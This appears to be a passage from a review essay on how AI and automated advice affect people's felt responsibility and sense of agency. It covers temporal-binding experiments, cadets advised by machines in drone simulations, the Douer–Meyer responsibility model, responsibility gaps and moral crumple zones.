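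The experiment was not much like using a real program, because the beep came between the instruction and the response, and participants had no reason to care where the square went. The second experiment, with 47 people in the analysis, dropped the beep and used the game with the moving character. Each move won or lost 10 points. This time participants showed binding for the voice, underestimating the delay between key press and voice by 42 ms. They overestimated the delay between voice and movement by 31 ms, but this error was not significantly different from zero. Neither figure depended reliably on whether they had chosen the direction.

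Choosing affected only participants' stated judgements. When they had picked the direction, they mostly said that they had caused the movement. People who could choose went for the points 99% of the time, so choice and success went together. But success alone doesn't explain their judgements, because when the computer chose, they mostly denied causing the gains as well as the losses.

The evidence that people feel no agency over the final outcome is weaker. The second interval began with the computer's voice, so participants were timing the gap between two things the computer did. People don't normally show binding between events they only watch, so participants might have felt some agency over the movement without showing it on this measure.

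The statistics raise a further problem. Didion and colleagues adjusted the errors for the length of the interval, then tested whether the remaining errors differed from zero. In an ordinary regression, these remaining errors average zero over all the trials, so if the estimates for one interval are too short, the estimates for the other must be too long. The results therefore support only the relative conclusion that participants bound the voice to their key press more tightly than they bound the movement to the voice. Didion and colleagues did find a similar pattern in the unadjusted errors of their first experiment.

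Despite these problems, people instructing a computer resemble the human commanders in the 2018 study. Both groups readily said that they had caused what happened, but their perception of time showed little sign of it. This evidence is about people who give orders, though, and a radiologist who follows a program's recommendation is in the position of someone receiving them.

### Cadets with an AI adviser

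The most direct test of the comparison had cadets play drone operators who received advice from a machine. *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023) reports a pilot study of 31 cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy. A grid representing a radar display showed scattered groups of ten allies and, in two thirds of the trials, one enemy. If the cadet didn't attack, the enemy would kill five allies. An attack would kill the enemy, but in the morally difficult trials it could also kill 10, 20 or 30 nearby allies, with a probability between 0.1 and 0.5 depending on their distance.

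If $N$ allies are at risk with probability $p$, an attack costs fewer allies on average when

$$pN < 5.$$

For example, with 10 allies at a risk of 0.3, the expected loss is 3, so attacking is better by this standard. With 30 allies at a risk of 0.2, the expected loss is 6, so holding fire is better.

The cadets completed one block of trials at each of three levels of support. At the lowest level, they could highlight the area around the enemy. The middle level added a coloured scale showing the risk to allies. The highest level replaced the scale with a yes-or-no recommendation based on expected losses. A tone sounded shortly after each decision, and the cadet estimated the length of the delay. After each block, the cadet rated how responsible they felt for their decisions, from −100 to 100.

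Average ratings fell from 84 with the least support to 72 with the risk scale and 59 with the recommendation. Binding did not change reliably with the level of support. Cadets chose the option with lower expected losses slightly more often with the recommendation than with the risk scale (96% against 93% of all trials), but the level of support had no significant effect on how often they attacked.

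The follow-up, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (Salatino and colleagues, 2025), varied the kind of advice. Cadets played drone operators without AI support, with an aggressive AI, and with a conservative one. The AI's advice influenced their decisions in morally difficult situations, and they reported feeling less responsible with either AI than without one.

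The implicit measure followed a different pattern, indicating more agency in the morally difficult situations than in the others. In the pilot, binding had instead been weaker in the difficult trials, but Salatino and colleagues warned that a flaw in the pilot's program may have distributed the delays unevenly between types of trial. The two experiments therefore provide little evidence about how moral difficulty affects binding. In both, participants reported less responsibility when they had support from a machine.

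Under orders, both measures usually fall, whereas in the pilot only stated responsibility did. The size of the fall differs too. In the table, the cadets' ratings are converted to a scale from 0 to 100:

| Source of the instruction | Without it, or free to refuse it | With it | Fall | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimenter's orders, 2016 | 87 | 35 | 52 | Weaker |
| Another volunteer's orders, 2018 | 89 | 41 | 48 | Weaker |
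| Another volunteer's orders on a screen, 2018 | 83 | 37 | 46 | Weaker |
| Program's recommendation, 2023 | 92 | 79 | 13 | No reliable change |

The recommendation lowered felt responsibility about a quarter as much as the orders did. The comparison is rough, because people may use a scale with negative numbers differently, and the cadets had basic visual support even in the first block. Cadets might also have admitted to a smaller change than they felt. Still, the gap is too large to dismiss easily.

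Another detail of the pilot counts against the comparison with orders. About half of the fall in felt responsibility had already occurred with the risk scale, which didn't recommend an action. Cadets may have felt less responsible because a machine had done some of their work, as the simple view of automation predicts, and not because they had been told to fire. An experiment could separate these explanations by comparing a recommendation based on expected losses with one that cadets knew to be arbitrary. The arbitrary recommendation would do none of their work, so any remaining fall would come from being told what to do.

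### Advice that people can refuse

Unlike advice, an order comes from someone with authority, and the person who receives it is not supposed to refuse and may be punished for refusing.

Authority seems to matter least, since agents' ratings in the 2018 experiments fell almost as far when the commander was another volunteer, who would soon be taking orders herself, as when an experimenter was in charge. Even if authority does matter, machines may be able to acquire it. *Robots in the moral loop* cites research in which people obeyed robot authority figures about as much as human ones.

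Punishment can't explain the laboratory results either, since none of the shock experiments penalized refusal. In the 2022 experiment, 13 of the 48 participants disobeyed the experimenter on some trials. A soldier who refuses an order risks far more, so these experiments may understate the effect of real orders on the sense of agency.

The freedom to refuse is different. In the second 2018 experiment, agents saw an instruction on the screen in every condition, but in one condition they could ignore it, and they did so on about a third of trials. They then rated themselves 83% responsible, compared with 37% when they had to obey, and their estimates averaged 372 ms instead of 413 ms. Of all the conditions in the human experiments, this one is the closest to AI advice, and agents' responses were much more like free choice than obedience. The experiment had no trials without an instruction,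 so it can't show that optional instructions have no effect. (Whether agents who feel more responsible also refuse more harmful orders is a separate question.)

People who are free to refuse a machine's advice may still follow it. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, participants in a drone warfare simulation judged whether ambiguous images showed enemies or civilians, and could keep or reverse their judgement after an AI agent gave feedback. They didn't know the feedback was random, and the researchers describe the result as overtrust. In the simulation reported in *Split-Second Decisions*, military cadets and officers were more likely to make a wrong and morally questionable choice if an AI had recommended it. They reported feeling less responsible when working with the AI, but seemed to adjust their sense of responsibility when its advice was wrong, which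 suggests that they still judged the advice for themselves, at least afterwards.

Whether following an AI resembles obeying orders therefore depends less on the AI than on the rules around it. If the radiologist can overrule the program with one click, its recommendation is advice, and she will probably keep most of her felt responsibility. If the hospital requires a written justification whenever she disagrees and counts her disagreements each month, the same recommendation comes much closer to an order. None of these studies varied how hard it was to refuse while keeping the recommendation the same. If felt responsibility depends on the freedom to refuse, it should fall as refusing gets harder, even among people who would have agreed with the program anyway.

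## The case that feeling less responsible can be accurate

A radiologist may be able to overrule a program with one click but almost never have a reason to. If the program finds nearly every tumour and she rarely sees anything it missed, the hospital would get much the same results without her. When she feels less responsible for those results, she may have noticed how little she adds to them. The cadets who felt less responsible when a program advised them could also have been right, since the program had worked out the expected losses for them.

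A person's feeling of responsibility is accurate by a causal standard if it matches their causal contribution, so it should fall as the machine does more. It may have no reason to fall if the standard is instead the duties that come with their job. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, have done most of the work on the causal standard.

### The uncertainty that the machine leaves open

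Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define a person's causal responsibility as a share of uncertainty. Imagine an observer who knows everything the machine measured, concluded and recommended, and who tries to predict which action will follow. If the observer can always predict it, the person's share is 0. If knowing about the machine doesn't help at all, the share is 1. In general,

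$$\text{Resp}(Z) = \frac{H(Z \mid Y_1,\dots,Y_m, Y_a, Y_s)}{H(Z)}.$$

Here $Z$ is the action that finally happens. $Y_1$ to $Y_m$ are the machine's measurements of $m$ features of the situation, $Y_a$ is its analysis (the probability it gives to each possible state of the world), and $Y_s$ is the action it selects. $H$ stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z),$$

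where $p(z)$ is the probability of action $z$. Two equally likely actions have an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain action has an entropy of 0. The numerator is the conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about $Z$ that remains for someone who knows the machine's variables.

Many programs only give a verdict, $Y$, and leave the final choice, $X$, to a person. The formula then becomes

$$\text{Resp}(Z) = \frac{H(X \mid Y)}{H(X)} = \frac{H(X,Y) - H(Y)}{H(X)},$$

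where $H(X,Y)$ is the entropy of the two together.

Suppose a program marks half of all scans as suspicious and half as clear, and the radiologist follows it 90% of the time, whichever mark it gives. Her own decisions also split evenly, so $H(X)$ is 1 bit. Once we know the program's mark, we are only unsure whether she followed it:

$$H(X \mid Y) = -0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47.$$

Her share is therefore about 0.47. If she follows the program 99% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.08.

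She overruled the program on only 10% of scans, but her share is 0.47 because nobody could tell from the program's mark which scans those would be, so her decision on every scan was somewhat uncertain. The share isn't the fraction of decisions she made or of the blame she deserves for a mistake. It also doesn't measure whether she improved the results. Overruling the program on a random tenth of scans would give the same 0.47, and always doing the opposite of what it recommended would give 0, because its marks would still predict every decision she made.

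The formula also doesn't distinguish influence from agreement. Suppose she reads every scan before looking at the program's mark and agrees with it 99% of the time because both are usually right. Her share is still 0.08. That is a reasonable measure of what Douer and Meyer call her unique contribution, since the outcomes would hardly differ without her. But she read every scan herself, and it would be odd to tell her she was wrong to feel responsible for that work.

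Douer and Meyer's model predicts what share of responsibility a rational user should have if they know how good the machine is. It represents the ability to tell tumours from healthy tissue, or targets from non-targets, as a sensitivity, which is the distance between the averages of two overlapping distributions, in standard deviations. In their main example, an automatic weapon, the operator's share drops below 20% when the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and approaches zero at three times as sensitive.

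The operator's share of responsibility can stay high even with a much better machine if the machine's designers weigh errors differently from the operator. For example, they may have set it to raise many false alarms so that it misses almost nothing. In one calculation, a large enough difference in weighting raised the operator's share from under 10% to between 40% and 50%.

By this measure, the operator's share in the outcome is the same whether the weapon waits for approval or fires unless the operator stops it, because the operator has the same information in both cases. Requiring a person's approval therefore doesn't in itself give that person a larger share. The model doesn't include time pressure, however, which could easily make the shares differ.

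### Three ways of measuring responsibility

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested whether people's ratings of their responsibility match their share of it. They had 60 students play quality inspectors. On each trial, the student saw a rectangle representing an item and judged from its height whether the item was intact or defective. Defective items were usually taller, but the heights overlapped. A red or green square showed the verdict of a classification system that judged the item independently.

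The researchers made the heights overlap more for half of the students, who could have been right about 69% of the time without help, compared with about 87% for the others. Every student worked with two systems, one that was right 69% of the time and one that was right 87%. They made 100 decisions with each, and only the last 50 counted. A correct answer earned a point, discarding an intact item cost a point, and passing a defective one cost two.

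In the table, the theoretical share is what a perfectly rational user would have had, and the measured share comes from the students' actual decisions. The last two columns are average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Student and system | Theoretical share | Measured share | Own contribution | "A human remains responsible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker student, weaker system | 69% | 77% | 4.3 | 5.9 |
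| Weaker student, better system | 12% | 46% | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| Stronger student, weaker system | 87% | 85% | 4.9 | 5.9 |
| Stronger student, better system | 47% | 60% | 3.9 | 5.0 |

Students' ratings of their own contribution and their measured share both fell when the system was better and rose when the students were better. Weaker students with the better system had reason to feel that they contributed little, but they also departed furthest from the theory, taking a share of 46% when it should have been 12%. They overestimated their own ability and would have done better to copy the system every time.

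In a second experiment, 30 students did the harder version of the task with two equally sensitive systems. One gave each kind of error the same weight the students did. The other was set to catch 99.6% of defective items, which meant also flagging 65% of intact ones. From the first system to the second, the theoretical share rose from 12% to 73%, the measured share from 43% to 85%, and students' ratings of their own contribution from 2.3 to 4.2. The students were evidently responding to how useful the system was for their purposes, not just to how much technology was involved.

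Across the six combinations of student and system, the measured share correlated almost perfectly with the theoretical one (r = 0.98) and closely with the ratings (r = 0.94). But these correlations compare six averages, so they are weak evidence about any one student, and they can be high even when people consistently take too large a share. The ratings also depended more on how good the system seemed than on what the student had contributed. If that holds elsewhere, a system that seems better than it is could make people feel less responsible than their share warrants.

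A bigger problem is that none of the questions about the students' own "responsibility" mentioned responsibility. Students rated whether they had used the system's indications, whether they had relied on them more than on their own ability, and whether they could have done as well without them. Their answers show that people can judge their contribution fairly well, but not how responsible anyone felt for a defective item that got through.

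One question did ask directly about responsibility, namely whether a human aided by the system "remains responsible for the classification process". Ratings were above the middle of the scale in all four combinations, including the one in which students rated their own contribution at only 2.5. Douer and Meyer put the two sets of ratings on a common scale and conclude that people judged another person's responsibility much as they judged their own. But rescaling removes the difference in level between the two sets, which could be the most interesting part, because students may have thought that someone can contribute little and still be responsible.

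A later paper, *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2020), compared the two points of view by asking 30 pairs of students matching questions. In each pair, one student did the harder version of the task while the other watched from behind.

| | Theoretical share | Measured share | Worker's rating | Observer's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
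| Weaker system | 69% | 81% | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Better system | 12% | 49% | 2.5 | 3.1 |

Workers and observers both saw that the worker contributed less with the better system, but the workers' ratings fell by 2.0 points and the observers' by only 1.1. The workers were not always the better judges, though, since they rated their own ability to spot defects above the weaker system's when the two were equally good. A person's sense of having contributed little seems more trustworthy when the machine is clearly superior than when both make many mistakes.

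### A tank full of milk

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applies the model to an Israeli cheese factory. A sensor on each of the factory's 30 milk tanks signals when the tank is empty, and the control-room operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a short circuit in one of the sensors produces a false alert. Flushing a tank that still holds milk costs 5,040 shekels on average, while walking over to check a tank that turns out to be empty costs 750.

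The alerts are so reliable that even an operator who suspects a false one should expect the tank to be empty 99.775% of the time. Flushing it then has an expected cost of about 11 shekels (0.00225 × 5,040), compared with almost 750 for checking. A rational operator therefore always obeys the alert and has a share of zero.

Douer and colleagues asked five employees about an operator who had obeyed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. A control-room operator thought the operator in the story bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor held him fully responsible, and the quality manager, the chief financial officer and a production worker gave similar answers. Douer and colleagues see the harsher judgments as a bias against people who rightly trust a machine, though they call the answers anecdotal.

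The managers may have been partly right. In the story, the shift supervisor had filled that tank only half an hour earlier, and a full tank usually lasts about four hours. Anyone who knew this had good reason to doubt the alert, and the supervisor complained that the operator should have called him. The calculation leaves out the option of calling him. It also uses the reliability of alerts in general, although the employees were judging this particular alert.

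Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, accept that an average share can't settle who was responsible for a single event. For those cases they propose measuring how much of the information behind the decision came from the person:

$$\text{share} = \frac{d_M}{d_M + d_P}.$$

Both distances start from the probabilities that a rational person would give to the possible states of the world using all the available information. $d_M$ is the distance from these to the probabilities based on the machine's information alone, and $d_P$ is the distance to those based on the person's information alone. Douer and Meyer use the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If the person's own information doesn't change the probabilities, $d_M$ is 0 and so is the share.

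In their example, a system flags an item as a signal. On the system's evidence alone, the chance of a signal is 72%, but the person sees such strong evidence against it that the combined chance is only 8%. By this measure, the person supplied 79% of the information. By a second measure, which compares the expected payoff of the chosen action with that of the best one, rejecting the flag was entirely reasonable. If the item turns out to be a signal, the person contributed most to the mistake but did nothing wrong. So even people with a large causal share in a mistake don't always have reason to blame themselves.

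### Four hundred approvals a day

Suppose a supervisor in a benefits office has to review 400 recommendations from an AI system in an eight-hour day, which leaves her 72 seconds for each. Half are to pay a claim and half are to refuse one. She reverses four a day, two of each kind, so her share is 0.08. One day she approves a refusal, and a family doesn't get money it was entitled to.

She may feel that she had little to do with this, and by the model's standard she is right. But if she had approved all 400 without opening a file, her share of responsibility would have been zero, and by that standard she would have been right to feel that she contributed nothing. People can lower this measure of responsibility by neglecting their work, so it cannot be the only one that matters.

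The obvious alternative is role responsibility, the duties that come with a position. Douer and Meyer distinguish it from causal responsibility and warn that when the two differ, people may face unjustified liability and blame themselves for results they barely influenced. But it is often appropriate for them to differ. A lifeguard at a quiet pool makes no difference to the outcome on most days but still has a duty to watch the swimmers. Likewise, the supervisor's job is to catch the few refusals that the system gets wrong.

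The same reasoning appears in research on hiring and writing. An HR professional who uses AI to screen applicants still has the task of selecting qualified people, according to *Check the box!*, and laws that require human oversight add a duty to monitor the system. *Owning what one did not make* proposes that people who have little influence over an AI-assisted work may feel less answerable for it. It adds that this doesn't excuse a publisher from checking the text. The predicted drop in felt responsibility hasn't been tested for creative work.

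A duty has to be possible to carry out, however. If a claim takes ten minutes to check, nobody can check 400 in a day, and it is unreasonable to tell the supervisor that she remains responsible for each of them. She can still decide which claims to check carefully. If she gave 380 routine claims five seconds each, she would have about 22 minutes for each of the other 20. She is responsible for choosing sensibly and for telling her managers that most approvals mean very little.

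Relying on the system is also a choice. *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (Nyholm, 2017) gives the example of a dangerous device that runs on a randomising algorithm. Its user can't predict or control what it does, but anyone who knows this and uses it anyway is responsible for the harm. The formula leaves out this responsibility because it takes the way a person uses the machine as given. It assigns a share of zero both to a supervisor who always follows the system and to one who always reverses it, even though the choice between these policies decides every claim.

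This argument applies less to the supervisor than to her employer. She probably didn't choose the system or the quota, and she may not be free to stop using the system. Her employer chose both and could have tested how often the system makes mistakes. A clinician whose hospital has bought a diagnostic program is in much the same position as the supervisor, even if she worries about liability.

### The responsibility gap

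Some philosophers think nobody is responsible for what certain machines do. The term "responsibility gap" goes back to a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias on machines that learn. He argued that people can be responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour. A learning machine changes its behaviour with experience, so neither its makers nor its users can fully predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that it would be unfair to blame them, and that there is nobody else to blame.

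Nyholm summarises a similar argument by Robert Sparrow about autonomous weapons. The programmers can't be responsible because they can't predict or control what the weapon will do, and the commanding officer can't be responsible because the orders don't fully determine what it does. The weapon acts for reasons of its own but can't suffer punishment, so holding it responsible makes no sense.

If this is right, the supervisor's feeling is accurate in a stronger sense than the model allows, because neither she nor anyone else is responsible for the wrong refusal. But the argument generalizes too quickly from a single mistake. Nobody may be able to predict which family the system will wrongly refuse, but if tests show that 1% of its recommendations are wrong, the office can expect about four mistakes a day, just as the owner of Nyholm's random device can expect it to hurt someone. Managers who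 approve the system knowing this are responsible for those mistakes, even if they never learn the families' names.

Nyholm's main reply is that most machines don't act independently. Self-driving cars and military robots pursue goals and follow rules, but people start, supervise and can stop them. He compares this to a hierarchy in which some agents act under the authority of others, and concludes that there is much less room for responsibility gaps than many ethicists think. The public also seems to think supervision matters. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, participants held the supervisor of an AI system more responsible when the system was supervised than when it was completely autonomous.

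The reply is convincing when the people in charge have real authority and enough time to use it. In the benefits office, the managers started the system, an outside company may maintain it, and the supervisor has 72 seconds to stop each mistake. Calling the system "supervised" implies that someone is responsible, but it doesn't settle how to divide the responsibility among them. It could even suggest the wrong person, since the supervisor may have the least control.

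### Moral crumple zones

One of Nyholm's cases shows how this can happen. In May 2016, a Tesla in autopilot mode crashed into a truck that its sensors had failed to detect, and the man in the car died. Tesla expressed sympathy but insisted that the customer was "always in control and responsible". Google had accepted some responsibility three months earlier when one of its self-driving cars hit a bus.

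In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who, like the customer, takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. The name comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation of ethnographers, describes a moral crumple zone as protecting the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator. Elish developed the idea from well-known accidents, including the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of an Air France jet in 2009, and from how the media covered them.

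Elish chose famous accidents that illustrate this, so the case studies can't establish how common it is. But in the experiment reported in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants also mainly blamed the driver, even though they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash.

The supervisor fits the description well. Her name is on the refusal, and the office can dismiss her and keep the system. If she accepts the blame and feels fully responsible, she feels more responsible than she is, and this helps hide the decision to give her 400 claims a day. Douer and Meyer warn about this kind of self-blame.

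However, someone who approved a refusal without reading the file could say the same things in her defence. We can't use the idea of a moral crumple zone to tell the two cases apart, because it applies only once we know the person had little control. Her measured share doesn't help either, since it is close to zero both for a supervisor who couldn't have caught the mistake and for one who didn't look.

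The theoretical share is more useful here because it could estimate how much a careful supervisor would have contributed with the same files and the same 72 seconds, although the model would first have to account for time. If that share is also close to zero, the actual supervisor is right to feel that she could hardly have changed the outcome, and blaming her would make her a moral crumple zone. If the careful supervisor's share would have been 0.3, the actual supervisor's feeling that she contributed little is still accurate, but it doesn't excuse her.

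## Does the perceived time between action and outcome measure agency?

To decide whether people's feeling of control is accurate, researchers have to measure it. Much of the evidence on autopilots, robot partners and following orders relies on temporal binding, in which researchers take a shorter perceived delay between an action and its outcome as a sign of a stronger feeling of agency. If binding reflects something else, such as a belief that one event caused another, some of these findings aren't about agency.

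### The defence of binding

In *Temporal Binding, Causation, and Agency*, Hoerl, Lorimer and colleagues (2020) trace the idea to a 2002 experiment by Patrick Haggard, Sam Clark and Jeri Kalogeras, who used the clock method. When participants pressed a button to produce a tone, the press and the tone seemed closer together, an effect called binding. When a magnetic pulse to the brain made the hand twitch instead, the twitch and the tone seemed further apart. When only a click preceded the tone, the perceived times of the click and the tone did not shift. Because only the voluntary press made the tone seem closer, Haggard and colleagues proposed that binding reflects people's experience of their own agency.

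Later experiments with the clock have, on average, produced the same result. *Cognitive mechanisms underlying sense of agency* (2025), published in *Psychological Bulletin*, combines 75 studies. It reports a modest effect on the perceived time of the action and a large one on the perceived time of the outcome. Both effects were stronger when the action was more voluntary. The effect on the outcome also depended on the delay, how pleasant the outcome was, and which sense perceived it.

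A separate meta-analysis in the same paper covers 48 brain-imaging studies of agency. It links voluntary action to areas that prepare and control movement, and links the outcome's pleasantness and delay to other areas. The paper therefore proposes a compromise between theories based on motor prediction and those based on inference after the fact. Motor processes may contribute to both parts of binding, while other processes affect only the outcome part. None of the imaging studies measured binding, so the evidence connecting these brain areas to it is indirect. In a 2012 experiment reported in *Intentional Binding Is Driven by the Mere Presence of an Action*, binding seemed to depend on people's control over when the tone came, not on a motor prediction of it.

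Combining 75 studies reduces chance error but doesn't remove a flaw many of them share. Critics mainly object that earlier experiments changed several things at once when they took away the intention. The clock results also don't transfer easily to research on assistance, which mostly uses interval estimation or reproduction. Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues (2023) report in *Intentional Binding* that an earlier review put the typical effect for interval estimation at only 0.30 standard deviations. A 2022 comparison found no correlation between people's binding on the two methods.

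Defenders also argue that binding avoids the biases of self-report. Someone who has just given a stranger an electric shock has a motive to say that she didn't feel responsible, but no motive to report a longer delay. *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* notes that people may also guess what the researchers want to hear. These are good reasons to distrust ratings, but they don't show that binding measures agency, because many things that are hard to fake, such as a person's pulse, have no special connection with agency.

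Evidence from patients might link binding to the sense of agency. Mariano, Stanco and colleagues (2026), in *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting*, note that binding is typically altered in people whose sense of agency is disturbed, including people with schizophrenia who believe that something else controls them. But Dewey and Knoblich (2014), in *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?*, cite evidence that people with schizophrenia show stronger binding than usual. If stronger binding simply meant more felt control, they should feel unusually in control. They may instead connect actions with outcomes too readily, which fits a causal explanation of binding at least as well as one based on agency.

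### Taking the intention away

*Intentional binding without intentional action* (Suzuki, Lush and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known challenge to using perceived time as a measure of agency. Participants wore a virtual-reality headset and saw a virtual hand where their own hand was. In one condition they pressed a virtual button themselves. In another they kept still, watched the virtual hand press the button, and felt the same touch on the finger. In a third the button went down by itself. A tone followed each press, and participants estimated the delay between the press and the tone.

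Binding was equally strong whether participants pressed the button or only watched the hand do it, and weaker when the button moved by itself. According to NeuroBanter's *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019), a blog post by the team, participants in a follow-up reported more agency when they pressed the button themselves. The result also held in augmented reality. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that binding comes from combining sights, sounds and touches that seem to share a cause. They ask anyone who uses binding to measure agency to show an effect beyond the one this combination produces.

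Defenders could reply that people felt some agency over the moving hand. Cai (2024), for example, treats binding in people who watch an avatar act as a sign of agency based on observation. This is possible, but it makes it hard to test whether binding measures agency. If binding without an action is taken as evidence of a hidden feeling of agency, and there is no other evidence of that feeling, no result could show that binding measures something else.

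The result itself may not hold up. Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, ran three versions of the experiment with 26 people in each. They suspected that the original had missed a difference because people tend to guess near the middle of the range, so in the first version they grouped trials with the same delay. They mixed the delays in the second version, and in the third they also replayed each participant's own recorded movements, as Suzuki's team had done. In all three versions, participants estimated shorter delays when they pressed the button than when they watched the hand.

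The difference shrank from 64 to 32 ms as the procedure came closer to the original. In the first version, the data were over 3,000 times more likely if there was a difference than if there wasn't, but in the third they were only about four times more likely. Wiesing and Zimmermann's explanation for the conflict failed, because presenting the delays together didn't measurably reduce guessing near the middle. They now suspect that Suzuki's hand-tracking equipment was less precise, but nobody has tested this.

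Even if the difference is real, it may not come from intention. Participants who watched the virtual hand had no intention to press, but they also felt no movement in their own arm. To separate the two, an experimenter has to move the participant's finger. *No evidence in favor of the existence of “intentional” binding* (Kong, Aberkane and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in Lyon that did this, each with 43 people. In earlier work, participants knew when they would press but couldn't predict when the experimenter would push. The Lyon experiments addressed this by making a cross vanish from the screen shortly before each press. The cross also vanished before the first event in a third condition, in which participants only watched or listened.

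The outcome was a tone in one experiment and a virtual light bulb in the other. The table shows average estimates in milliseconds alongside those from Düsseldorf. The third column gives estimates for the watched virtual hand in Düsseldorf and for the pushed finger in Lyon.

| Experiment | Own press | Hand moves without intention | No hand involved | Intended press shorter by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
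| Düsseldorf, same delays together | 271 | 335 | 308 | 64 |
| Düsseldorf, mixed delays | 315 | 351 | 346 | 36 |
| Düsseldorf, own movements replayed | 378 | 410 | 411 | 32 |
| Lyon, tone | 287 | 303 | 336 | 17 |
| Lyon, light bulb | 245 | 238 | 274 | −7 |

When participants' fingers moved, intending the movement made little or no difference to binding. The tone experiment was inconclusive, but the light-bulb data were almost seven times more likely if intention had no effect than if it had one. In the light-bulb experiment, participants showed clear binding when their finger was pushed, compared with the outside event, so people can show binding without intending to move.

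These numbers are better evidence against a large effect of intention than against a small one. Kong and colleagues based their expected effect on the largest one in an earlier study, 122.5 ms. If they had expected an effect smaller than about 57 ms, the light-bulb result would no longer have met their standard for evidence against an effect. Effects relevant to assistance are often smaller than 57 ms. Medium help with a cursor changed estimates by 26 ms, and recorded orders by 22 ms.

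The tone result also depends on whether the analysis includes 12 people affected by a timing error. Without them, it becomes evidence against an effect of intention. But the error affected only the outside events, so it is no particular reason to exclude these people when comparing the two kinds of press.

### A press without responsibility

Gutzeit and colleagues had people press a key deliberately in both conditions and changed only whether they felt responsible for what followed. This is closer to the situation of someone using an AI program, who still presses the keys but may not feel that the result is hers.

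The researchers first checked that their task produced the usual effect. Forty people either pressed a key that turned a white icon yellow 300, 500 or 700 ms later, or watched an icon appear and change colour by itself. They then held down the space bar for as long as they thought the delay had lasted. They underestimated the delay by 149 ms when they had pressed the key and by 79 ms when they had only watched.

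In the second experiment, another 40 people pressed a key on every trial. In one condition, the press again turned a white icon yellow. In the other, the icons had already been changing colour at random, so the change after the press looked as if it would have happened anyway. Participants felt responsible for the change to yellow but not for the random-looking one. Yet they underestimated the delay by 131 ms in the first condition and 143 ms in the second. The data were about seven times more likely if responsibility had no effect on binding than if it strengthened it.

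Gutzeit and colleagues ran this last analysis only after finding no significant difference, and binding in the two conditions did differ at the shortest delay. Still, their experiment shows that felt responsibility can change a lot while average binding barely changes. They suggest that people compress the perceived time between any events that seem to belong together, such as the parts of a single trial.

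### Binding as a belief about causes

The main alternative to the agency account is that people perceive two events as closer together in time when they believe that one caused the other. Hoerl and colleagues connect this with people's assumption, when learning about causes, that effects follow soon after them. If you believe that a switch turned on a light, you perceive the delay as closer to what you would expect between a cause and its effect. In a related illusion, people sometimes perceive two events in the wrong order when they believe that the later one caused the earlier one.

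Several experiments by the psychologist Marc Buehner support this account. In one, people who only watched a machine press a button still showed binding between the press and what followed. In another, he repeated the 2002 experiment but used a machine to press down the participant's finger instead of making the hand twitch. Binding was weaker than with a voluntary press but didn't disappear. With Gruffydd Humphreys, he found that an intentional action produced no binding if it didn't cause the second event.

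According to *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception*, this explanation also fits the 2002 finding that a twitch caused by a magnet and the tone after it seemed further apart in time than they were. People presumably had no reason to think that such a twitch would produce a tone.

A simple formula shows how this could explain the results on automation without mentioning agency. Let $t$ be the real delay, $b$ the strength of the belief that the press caused the outcome, from 0 to 1, and $k$ the largest proportion by which belief can shorten the delay. The perceived delay is then

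$$\hat{t} = t\,(1 - kb).$$

Suppose that $k$ is 0.2 and the delay is 1,500 ms. A participant who is almost sure that her button press resolved an aircraft conflict, with $b = 0.9$, perceives 1,230 ms. If the autopilot chose the heading, she may give her press less of the credit. With $b = 0.5$, she perceives 1,350 ms, and a researcher would report that automation had weakened her feeling of agency. At a delay of 200 ms, the same change in belief would add only 16 ms. (The numbers are invented, and binding doesn't always grow with the delay, but it often does in interval experiments.)

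The causal account still has to explain why voluntary actions often produce more binding than events people only watch. Two mechanisms, one for agency and one for causation, may add together. Hoerl and colleagues prefer a single mechanism in which taking part strengthens the causal belief. For example, someone who decides when to press a button can rule out a hidden timer that triggers both the button and the tone, whereas someone who only watches the button go down cannot.

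This makes the causal account flexible, perhaps too flexible. If choice, freedom and effort can all strengthen a causal belief, the account can explain nearly anything the agency account can, unless researchers measure the belief separately. The random colour changes are hard to explain on either account. People who don't feel responsible for a change presumably don't believe they caused it, so their binding should have been weaker. Hoerl's account could explain the result only if people perceived a causal link that they rejected on reflection.

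### Reversed effects and conflicting methods

Binding also varies widely between people. *Intentional binding: unintentional artifact?*, a conference abstract, reports a pilot study and a reanalysis of a public dataset. Both showed the expected binding on average, but 15 of 35 people in the pilot and 11 of 20 in the dataset had an average shift opposite to the expected direction for the action, the outcome or both.

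That sounds worse than it is, because each person had two chances to show a reversal. If a quarter of people had a reversed action shift and a quarter had a reversed outcome shift, independently of each other, about 44% would have at least one. A quarter is roughly what you'd expect from a moderate effect with a lot of noise or real variation between people. So the reversals don't disprove binding as an average effect, but they do mean that nobody should use binding to decide whether a particular radiologist has lost her sense of agency.

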